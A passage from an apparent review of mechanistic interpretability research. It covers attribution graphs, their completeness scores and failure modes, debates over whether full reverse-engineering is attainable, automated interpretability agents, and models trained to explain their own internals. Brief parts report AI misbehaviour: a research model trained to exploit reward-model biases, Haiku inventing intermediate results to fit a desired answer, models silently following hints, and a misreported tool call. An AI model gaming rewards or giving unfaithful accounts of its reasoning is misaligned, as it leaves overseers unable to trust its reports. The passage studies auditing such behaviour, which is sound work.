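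These interventions were stronger than ordinary ablation. Lindsey and colleagues set features to negative multiples of their original values, and Ameisen and colleagues say that setting them to zero was often not enough to change the output. They suspect the reason is that the features capture only part of each mechanism. Some of the confirmation is automatic, because when researchers suppress a feature, the same weights determine both what the graph predicts for the features it directly feeds and how those features respond, so the two are almost bound to agree. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence, and the switch to Sacramento would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Arora and colleagues later found a neuron circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that takes the same two steps.

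### How often it works, and how much it covers

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the researchers say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. "Satisfying" is their own judgement, so another team might report a different rate.

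Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. Both use the absolute values of each node's inputs, scaled to add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of inputs that don't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output along paths with no error nodes.

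Imagine a chain that runs from a token through two features to the output, with error nodes supplying 20% of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%. For one representative graph from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
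| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types explain similar shares of each step, but separate transcoders tend to produce longer paths, with more steps where errors can enter. Later improvements have been smaller. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts. Its own cross-layer design has a replacement score 0.04 higher than that of a per-layer design with the same number of active features.

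A score of 0.61 doesn't mean that researchers understand 61% of the computation, because the score counts every feature as explained, whether or not anyone can interpret it, and takes the frozen attention patterns as given. The score also doesn't reliably track how well the replacement predicts text. In one experiment from a 2025 review of circuit tracing by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors, further training brought a GPT-2 replacement's predictions closer to the original's (the KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20), but its replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore treats replacement score and prediction quality as separate goals, and argues that a replacement should be able to explain behaviour fully on its own.

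Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether changes have the same effects in the local replacement model as in the original. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of ablating the first feature. In a broader test, they changed activations in both models and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the activations changed in the same direction and 0 means the directions were unrelated. Agreement got much worse over later layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so increasing a transcoder's size may not bring its mechanisms closer to the model's.

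The method fails completely on some prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why Haiku refused. Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and a famous name switches them off. Ameisen and colleagues could see this only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

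### Adding attention

When attention is frozen, the graph shows what information each head moves but not why the head attends to one token instead of another. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows "Sally" features leading to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show how the model selected that word from everything earlier in the text.

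Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this choice. A head decides how much to attend to a token by calculating a score from two activations, *x* at the current token and *z* at the earlier one. If both are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

score = xᵀWz = Σ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀWdⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

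Here *fᵢ* and *gⱼ* are the strengths of the features at the two tokens, *dᵢ* and *dⱼ* are their directions, and *W* comes from the head's weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to that token.

In the Aunt Sally example, some attention heads first copy information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the attention scores of these later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

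The method also revealed a mechanism that Kamath and colleagues hadn't expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and others do so if they clash. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the scores of both kinds of head changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

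To make this work, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with SAEs at every layer of the residual stream, so the influences passing through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply even less beyond the prompt they came from. Attention to one token also depends on how the other tokens score, and the method doesn't automatically identify why the others scored lower. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" features that directed attention to option B, but error nodes hid much of how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

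Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2 attend to fewer tokens. After this training, explaining 90% of the influence between features took 3.4 times fewer attention heads. As with weight-sparse transformers, the explanation applies to the modified model.

### When the replacement skips a step

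A cross-layer transcoder can predict every MLP output correctly and still get the mechanism wrong. Suppose one layer of a model computes whether *x* and *y* are both true, and the next layer computes whether *z* is true as well. The transcoder could use a single first-layer feature that detects when all three are true and writes the answer directly to the second layer. This needs one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it, but the graph shows the model's two-step computation as one step.

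*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder represented multi-step circuits as sums of single-step circuits. In preliminary evidence from real language models, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk in their Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the shorter cross-layer graph did not.

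This problem affects some findings more than others. The penalty favours shortcuts, so it can't easily explain why the Dallas graph contains a Texas step. But when a cross-layer graph shows a direct connection, such as the one from Dallas to Austin, the model may be using intermediate steps that the graph leaves out.

### Other models and audits

In May 2025, Anthropic released the method as open-source software. By the time Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath published their review later that year, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. Several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on small Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-2 models, though these models' behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to a model that reads images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts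 it to one that generates them. For long conversations, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives each feature one node per turn instead of one per token.

Others have automated the analysis. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that groups the features in a graph and describes the groups, work that Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model rated 1,000 annotated graphs of Wikipedia snippets. Researchers reviewed the 10 most promising and found two interesting. In one, many river features were active when a model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model continued with "of the Flathead River".

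Anthropic also tried the method on a research model that it had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Features representing these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came through other features, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". Lindsey and colleagues also found Haiku, which customers were using, working backwards from a desired answer and inventing an intermediate result to fit.

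Showing that a model has no such problems is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous. Attribution graphs are better suited to checking a specific claim, and researchers have since used one to confirm a verbal explanation of a misreported tool call.

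### From one prompt to a whole model

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", which are records of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. The Dallas graph doesn't show how the model stores facts about states, or whether it would use the same route for a different city. An account of the whole model would also have to cover prompts that nobody has traced.

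Researchers have come closest to this with addition. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku computes the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9, while another estimates the size of the answer. Combining the two gives 95. Ameisen and colleagues then ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see when each feature was active. They found that most connections between the relevant features made sense and formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59.

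Few tasks have so few possible inputs. Even here, Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled several features when they relied on ordinary text. For instance, they labelled a feature for "6 + 9" as one that detects any sum ending in 5. Other researchers have found that some language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Graphs of the same task instead show a table of digit combinations, because transcoders, like SAEs, can lose geometric structure.

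Joining graphs for ordinary text would first require a way to recognize the same mechanism in different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none because of feature splitting. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) takes a small step toward recognizing shared mechanisms by combining graphs for several phrasings of one fact and discarding features whose effects are inconsistent.

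The connections would also have to hold beyond a single prompt. Part of the influence between two features comes from a fixed weight, *V*, which researchers can calculate without any prompt. Many of these are the interference weights described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues filter them using the activations *a* and *b* of the earlier and later feature:

adjusted weight = V × average of (a × b) / average of b

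If the two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. This removes many meaningless connections, but it also removes real ones where one feature always switches another off. The rest of the influence passes through attention heads and changes with every prompt, so a general account would need to explain where each head attends.

Finally, a joined account could not use the error corrections, because researchers can only calculate them by running the original model on each prompt. Without them, even the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose a different token from the original on half of the test prompts, even though it kept the original's attention layers.

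## Whether a complete account is attainable

A large share of every language model remains unexplained, and nobody has proved that this share must stay large or that it can shrink to nothing. The arguments on both sides come mostly from essays, talks and comment threads. They are hard to compare because "complete" can mean four things, and an argument that rules out one may not rule out the others. A complete account could cover every behaviour on every input, or only one behaviour on every input. It could also be an account that a person could extend to answer any question, or one that only a machine holds.

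### Too much detail for one person

A commenter under Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* considers full human understanding unattainable because of the amount of detail involved:

1. The world is very detailed, and AI systems absorb a lot of that detail.
2. No person can hold all of it.
3. So no person can answer arbitrary questions about an AI system without handing them to some other system.

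This is convincing, but few advocates expect anyone to keep a whole network in their head. Olah asked only that a person could work out the answer to a given question by going down to the relevant circuits. The commenter has a second argument against that version:

1. An answer is certain only if no hidden structure elsewhere in the network would overturn it.
2. Nobody can rule out such structure without the details of the rest of the network.
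3. So even one certain answer takes as much detail as a complete account.

Suppose someone asks whether a medical model ever uses the patient's sex when it diagnoses acid reflux. A researcher traces several diagnoses and finds that they depend only on symptoms. Another part of the model might still use the patient's sex when a rare phrase appears, and the traced circuit would not show this. The argument therefore casts doubt on both the extendable account and the account of a single behaviour on every input. It doesn't affect an explanation that covers only a fixed list of prompts, because a researcher can run them all.

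Ruling out a component's influence may take much less work than understanding the component. Suppose the part of a network that researchers understand puts the right answer ahead by 4.0 in the logits, and 100 other components can each change this lead by at most 0.01. Together they can change it by at most 1.0, so the right answer stays ahead whatever they compute. With 1,000 such components the limit is 10, which is larger than the lead, so the answer is no longer guaranteed. Gross and colleagues had this problem with worst-case errors adding up in their toy networks, and a large model has far more components.

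In practice, the 1,000 changes would probably not all have the same sign. If their signs were random, the total would typically be about √1000 × 0.01, or 0.3, and the answer would almost certainly be right. But this is an estimate, and the commenter's argument is about certainty.

Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether each explanation might hold only for one region of possible inputs, with no single explanation for all of them. An atlas similarly covers the globe with many maps, though no single flat map can do so without distortion. Attribution graphs are already a little like this, since each one explains a single prompt. With explanations for enough regions, a person could still answer any question about a particular input. To establish a claim about all inputs, such as "the model never lies", they would also have to show that the regions cover every possible input.

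### Estimates instead of proofs

A heuristic argument uses a network's structure to estimate how the network behaves, without proving that the estimate is right. ARC, the nonprofit behind AlgZoo, has developed this approach. The reasoning starts by treating quantities as unrelated, and corrects the result whenever someone finds a connection between them. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when features A and B are both active, and each is active on 1% of inputs. The first estimate is:

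P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one input in 10,000. If a researcher then discovers an earlier feature that causes half of A's activations and always activates B, the estimate rises to about 0.005, or one input in 200.

Such an estimate can cover events too rare to find by testing. If A and B were each active on one input in 100,000, independently of each other, the dangerous behaviour would occur on one input in ten billion. Researchers would have to run billions of inputs to see it once, while the estimate takes one multiplication. But hidden structure can still make the estimate badly wrong. In the earlier example, the first estimate was too low by a factor of 50, and the researcher could not have detected the error from the estimate itself.

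The commenter on Gao's essay has become less optimistic about heuristic arguments and now thinks that self-repair, and attention heads that work against the right answer, make such arguments hard in practice as well as in theory. In both cases, components compensate for or oppose one another, so an estimate that treats them as independent will be wrong. ARC's results are consistent with this concern, since its best estimates so far are for networks with random weights, which have no learned structure.

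The commenter also asks why anyone would still call the goal "ambitious" if its advocates settle for answers that are robust but not certain. The question is fair, because even a very good estimate can't support the claim that a model never does something. But it might support the claim that the model does it on fewer than one input in a billion, and aviation engineers make claims of that kind about aircraft parts. If a complete account can consist of such estimates, hidden structure no longer rules one out, although researchers would still have to find most of that structure.

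### Whether a short explanation exists

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticized the field for years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers, make an argument about length:

1. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes.
2. People can work only with a much shorter explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory.
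3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller.
4. So a usable explanation must leave a lot out, including the unusual cases in which AI systems often become dangerous.

They compare models to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another. They also describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

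The weakest part of this argument is the demand that the explanation fit in a paragraph, because none of the four meanings of "complete" requires that. If researchers could compress a terabyte a thousandfold, the explanation would be as long as a thousand large books, and people could still look things up in it. The point about unusual cases is much stronger, since any explanation shorter than the model might omit some of them. This is the biggest problem for an account of every behaviour on every input.

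In a 2023 debate with the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, transcribed in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that a network can handle new data only if what it has learned is simple. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, about as many as GPT-3 has weights, could fit GPT-3's training text but would fail on any new text, because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 handles new text, so Bushnaq expects its algorithm to have a description much shorter than its weights.

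Part of the reason is that different weights can produce the same behaviour, which a theory called singular learning theory takes into account. Imagine a network that computes *w₁w₂x* and must learn to output 6*x*. The weights 2 and 3 work, as do 1 and 6, or 1.5 and 4. The solutions form a curve, so this network has two weights but in effect only one parameter. In simple cases:

effective parameters = number of weights − number of independent ways to vary them without changing the output

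Segerie objected that some knowledge, such as the endgames that strong chess players memorize, has no short description. Bushnaq agreed, but said such knowledge is fairly easy to understand, because researchers can treat it as a database and concentrate on what triggers a lookup. This is a good answer for memorized facts, but it works less well for the cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott, in which many weak influences combine and no simple rule gives the right result.

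Bushnaq's argument also doesn't establish how short the description would be. He cites evidence that networks can generalize even when they have more weights than training examples. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than its number of weights, so a description shorter than its training data could still be very long.

A short description of a network might not help people understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. They also worry that models may use "alien concepts", which no person could grasp even with good teaching and tools. They call the opposite view explanatory optimism. Its strong version holds that people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, and its weak version holds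 that they can understand most of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either version, but they say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the weak version is false. The weak version may not be enough for safety, because the dangerous behaviour could be in the part that nobody can understand. Explaining every behaviour would require the strong version to be true.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn concepts from a machine. In the 2023 debate, Segerie pointed out that a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, had found only concepts that chess players already knew. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues have since found new ones and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. Neel Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this was the only example he knew of extracting superhuman knowledge from a model. He added that it took a lot of effort and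 that chess is easier than many other subjects. The experiment shows that a concept can be new to the best human experts and still be one they can learn. It can't show how many concepts are impossible to teach, since a lesson might fail only because the teaching was bad.

### What experience suggests

Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and his work on modular addition produced one of the best explanations of a trained network. When he entered the field, he thought researchers might understand everything important in a model, but he told 80,000 Hours that this hope "hasn't really panned out". Models have turned out to be messy in many ways, and he sees no realistic prospect of understanding them well enough to give robust guarantees.

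Nanda says researchers could be confident that a model isn't deceptive only if they knew that the parts they don't understand were too small to contain the deception. He doesn't expect them to reach that level of understanding, or any other method to provide a guarantee. He compares such a guarantee to a promise that a particular person will never betray you.

This is an inference from several years of work in which researchers kept finding new complications. That record is good evidence about the near future, but experienced researchers have changed their minds in both directions. Cammarata was pessimistic for years and now thinks the outlook may be far better than he feared. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America (2026), a news site. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings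 of top models.

Cammarata's figure of 90% of neurons with one main job and Hilton's figure of 0.01% could both be right. Someone may know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network computes it or what later layers do with it. The percentages also depend on how exact an explanation has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Researchers may already have complete accounts of some small networks at a low enough precision, but an account at the highest precision would have to explain the noise too.

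The choice of inputs also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability research began partly because models can behave in new ways in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text could fail in those situations.

Two leading teams have moved away from complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. These changes are weaker evidence against attainability than they may seem, because Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour that is already happening, which would be urgent even if a complete account were possible.

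### The comparison with biology

In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah complains that people treat interpretability as either trivial or impossible, when it might just be very hard. He suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel. But biology is difficult too, and nobody concludes from this that people can't understand cells. Olah suggests starting with a rigorous understanding of small portions of a network and gradually extending them.

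Nanda makes the same comparison and draws a more modest conclusion. He says training resembles evolution because both improve a system in small steps without pressure to make it understandable. Biologists have still achieved a great deal, although living things may be too complex for anyone ever to understand fully.

The history of biology fits Nanda's conclusion better. In 1986, biologists published a map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and they still can't explain everything the worm does. Interpretability researchers have some advantages that biologists studying a worm don't. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, they know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly, and can change any part of a network at any time. Networks may therefore be easier to explain completely than worms, but biologists have learned a great deal without a complete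 account of any organism.

Olah's plan also assumes that an explanation stays correct as the region around it grows. Researchers have to follow the connections that leave each region, and even the tidy quotation-mark circuit in the weight-sparse model omitted most of them. Olah saw superposition as the main obstacle. He said that until researchers understand it, a network could always behave unexpectedly. If Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition is less of a problem inside the MLPs.

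Understanding a network region by region could plausibly lead to an account that people can extend to new questions, because each new region would let them answer more. But a claim about every input may stay unproved until researchers understand the last region, since it could contain an exception.

Gao is optimistic because researchers are getting better results on stricter tests. He writes that they can now explain behaviours roughly as complex as the choice between "John" and "Mary" with about half a dozen channels and neurons, instead of more than two dozen whole attention heads. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models his team trained to be easier to interpret, but he guesses that researchers could extend the methods to existing models.

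This is real progress, mostly on explaining single behaviours, but we can't infer from it how far away a complete account is, especially when every current method scores zero on the strictest tests. Gao himself writes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", but defends the attempt because success would be very valuable.

### What automation changes

Until recently, one of the most concrete objections to complete reverse-engineering was the amount of human work it would take. But if one researcher would need about 3,000 years to explain ten million connections, a million AI agents working at the same speed would need little more than a day. AI agents already do much of the work in AI research, including some on interpretability. They wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and Cammarata recommends running experiments "at agentic scale"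 to test explanations.

It is less clear how well agents can explain circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces HYVE, a system that takes a circuit researchers have already located and repeatedly examines its parts, proposes hypotheses about them and tests these. It produced useful explanations, but no language model tested as the agent was best throughout. Reliability also depended on designing good tests and running the code correctly, so thinking of hypotheses didn't seem to be the main bottleneck on its own. A case study on a naturally trained model suggests that such agents could also look for mechanisms that earlier analyses missed.

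*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies an agent that designs its own experiments on one component after another. The researchers compared the agent's explanations with the human experts' in six circuit analyses from the literature. They warn that such comparisons have serious pitfalls. An agent may have read the published explanation during training, and when it disagrees with the experts, the experts may be wrong. The researchers therefore propose a measure based on functional similarity, which doesn't need human explanations for reference. A benchmark from September 2026, *SAEScientist-Bench*, tests whether agents can do research on SAEs autonomously.

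Li argues that automated methods are still limited by the tools they automate, and often just move the work of searching from a person to an agent. Agents could label every entry in an SAE's dictionary, but the labels would not describe the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Agents might invent better tools, so this limit may not be permanent.

Using more agents also makes weak tests more dangerous. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 1% of false explanations. If agents propose 1,000 of them for a component, about ten will pass, and someone who sees only those ten will think they are all well supported. Even without such errors, incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. Automation removes much of the objection about labour, but it doesn't increase how much detail a person can hold in mind.

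### An account that only a machine holds

If the details are too much for people but not for AI, perhaps an AI could keep the account for them. The commenter under Gao's essay wouldn't count this as human understanding, because the person would only be delegating the question. It also wouldn't meet the ambitious aim as Barez and colleagues describe it, which requires that people be able to understand the account.

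Someone who cares mainly about safety might still accept such an account, but it has to do more than predict outputs correctly. An exact copy of a network predicts every output, but nobody would call the copy an explanation. A useful account would have to let people answer questions that running the copy can't settle, such as whether any possible input makes the model reveal a password, and they would need a reason to believe the answer.

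A computer can produce a mathematical proof too long for anyone to read, and a much smaller program can check every step, so people need to trust only the checker. For example, a computer can verify the accuracy bounds in the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues even if nobody remembers why the proofs work. If an AI system found such a proof for a large model, people could be sure of one claim about every input, which is the most demanding kind of claim, without understanding the model. But nobody knows whether large models have proofs short enough to find and check.

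Without a proof, people would have to rely on the AI's answers and on experiments that test some of them. An AI that gives wrong answers only about rare inputs could pass many such experiments. Having a second AI check the first would help only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

In the research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez writes that "interpretability without human empowerment is incomplete." He would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice a mistake. In his example, a doctor learns that a model linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because the condition is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that this assumption doesn't hold for the patient and can correct it without knowing anything about the model's features or weights.

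This would give people much of what they wanted from an extendable account, because they could keep asking questions and get answers in their own terms. Barez's system is still a proposal. The doctor in the example can catch the error because it concerns medicine. If the machine's report of which features the model had used were wrong, the doctor could not tell, and someone would have to check the report against the model itself.

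## Training models to explain themselves with labels from partial tools

Researchers can use partial tools to answer narrow questions about a network, then use the answers as training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with three kinds of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They wanted to know whether a language model can learn to describe its own internals in words, and whether it describes them better than a different model with the same training does.

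Their method needs a procedure *T* that takes a target model *M* and a question *q* and returns an answer in words, *T(M, q)*. The explainer model gets the question and learns to output the same answer:

loss = −average over questions of log p(T(M, q) | q)

Here *p* is the probability that the explainer gives to the right answer. A question adds 0.69 to the loss when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. The explainer learns about *M* only through *T*, so training pushes it to repeat *T*'s mistakes.

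When a model "explains itself" in these experiments, the explainer starts as a copy of the target model, and training changes only the copy.

### Where the labels come from

The first kind of question is about which inputs activate a given direction in the target's residual stream. The directions come from SAE dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 131,000 entries per layer. Li and colleagues used Neuronpedia's descriptions of these entries, written by a language model, as labels. The explainer receives the direction itself in a question such as "What does ___ mean at layer 12?" Language models turn every word of a prompt into a list of numbers, and a direction is also a list of numbers, so researchers can fill the blank with the direction as if it were a word.

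The second kind asks how activation patching would change the output, and the experiment itself supplies the answer.

The third kind is about how the model's answer would change without part of the prompt. Li and colleagues took multiple-choice exam questions and added a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B". They ran the model with and without the hint. If it chose B with the hint and C without it, they labeled the question as one where removing the hint changes the answer to C. This procedure produces labels for something people want to know without looking inside the network. Earlier researchers had found that models follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning.

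### From a patching experiment to a training sentence

Here is how one patching label for Qwen3-8B comes about:

1. Researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", together with a list of possible answers. It answers "France".
2. They run it on "Rome is the capital of", with the same list, and save the activations at "Rome" in a block of nine layers.
3. They average the nine activations into one vector, *v*.
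4. They run the Paris sentence again, with *v* in place of the activations at "Paris" in those nine layers. Suppose the model now answers "Italy".
5. The label becomes "the most likely output would change to Italy". If the answer had stayed the same, the label would say that the output remains "France".

The explainer's question contains *v*, the layers, the token "Paris" and the Paris sentence, but not the Rome sentence. The explainer is meant to answer by identifying that *v* represents Rome and determining whether Qwen still relies on that position in those layers. By the later layers, Qwen may already have copied the relevant information to the last token, and then the swap changes nothing. Li and colleagues chose their examples so that the swap changed the output in about half of them.

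### How well the explainers do

Li and colleagues tested the feature descriptions on 1,550 held-out dictionary entries. A language model judged how similar each new description was to the one on Neuronpedia. Another model simulated the direction's activations from the description, and the simulator score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations, times 100.

They also tried the explainers on two kinds of vector that weren't in the training data: the full activation at a token, and the difference between the activations for two similar inputs. Both tests use the simulator score.

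| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity to reference | Simulator score | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
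| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The nearest-neighbours method copies the description of the most similar direction in the training data, so it measures how well memorization alone would perform. Li and colleagues gave the untrained model an advantage by keeping the best of its five attempts per vector.

Llama beats Qwen by about six points on similarity to the reference descriptions, and by far more on full activations and differences. Much of the wider gap seems to arise because Qwen and the 70B model represent things differently from the target. Each therefore needs a projection, a grid of weights that converts the target's vectors into a form it can use. With a projection that started from random weights, the 70B model scored 63.9 on similarity and 12.6 on full activations. When Li and colleagues first trained the projection to make the converted activations resemble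 the 70B model's own, the scores rose to 74.1 and 33.8, so the larger model had been able to describe the features but had trouble reading them.

Self-explanation also needs less data, which is useful when every label requires an experiment. With 0.8% of the labels (1,024 per layer), Llama reached 71% of its final similarity score, compared with 35% for Qwen and 55% for nearest neighbours.

For patching and hint deletion, an explanation counts as correct only if it accurately states both whether the output changes and what the output is afterwards. The table shows the percentage of correct explanations.

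| Target and question | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, patching | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, deleted hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, deleted hint | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

The "other model" is Llama when the target is Qwen, and vice versa. Each model explains itself better than the other explains it. The untrained scores show that neither model could already do these tasks. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about half.

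### Closely related models do as well

Llama-3-8B is an earlier version of the target, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the target after further training to follow instructions. Both describe the target's features about as well as the target does. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally gave better descriptions when their activations were more similar to the target's on the same text. On one measure the similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B and 85% for the Instruct version, but only 0.1% for Qwen.

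In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the model's instruction-trained version scored 57.1 on similarity to the reference descriptions, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. Instruction training probably made it better at writing descriptions, which mattered more than having exactly the same activations as the target. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a later system for describing SAE features, starts its explainers from the instruction-trained versions of its targets.

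For feature descriptions, an explainer apparently has to be similar to the target but doesn't have to be the same network. Similarity doesn't explain the results on deleted hints as easily. Those questions contain only text, so neither model has any vectors to translate, yet Qwen explains itself 25 points better than Llama explains it. A copy of Qwen still answers exam questions much as Qwen does, so it may be able to work out what it would have said without the hint. Li and colleagues didn't report how a model closely related to Qwen would do on this task.

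### Errors in the labels

The explainers learn from labels that are often wrong. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest possible score. In about 44 cases the Neuronpedia label was wrong or vague, and in 11 the judge had made a mistake. Another 18 features activated too rarely for anyone to describe them well. Only about 27 were plain errors by the explainer. One wrong label mentions technical terms from computing, but the feature responds to phrases like "rather than" and "not", which the explainer correctly described as phrases that express contrast.

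The explainer's simulator score (45.1) was even higher than that of the reference labels it had learned from (43.3). This can happen when mistakes in the labels are unrelated to each other. Suppose ten features respond to contrasts. Seven are labeled "contrasts", and the other three have three different wrong labels. If the explainer can't tell the ten apart, the loss is lowest when the explainer gives "contrasts" a probability of 0.7. That makes "contrasts" its most likely answer for all ten, including the three with bad labels. But if the seven shared one wrong label, the explainer would learn to give that label to all ten.

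The result therefore shows that training can average out scattered errors, but not that it removes errors the labels share. If Neuronpedia's descriptions generally fit a feature's strongest activations but not its weaker ones, the explainer's descriptions will probably do the same. The scores are also low in absolute terms, since a correlation of 0.45 means the predictions account for roughly a fifth of the variation in the real activations.

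In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested how many random errors this kind of training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions about deleted hints and replaced some labels with wrong answers. The model learned to explain itself when at least 70% of the labels were right, but not when 60% or fewer were.

### Labels that go out of date

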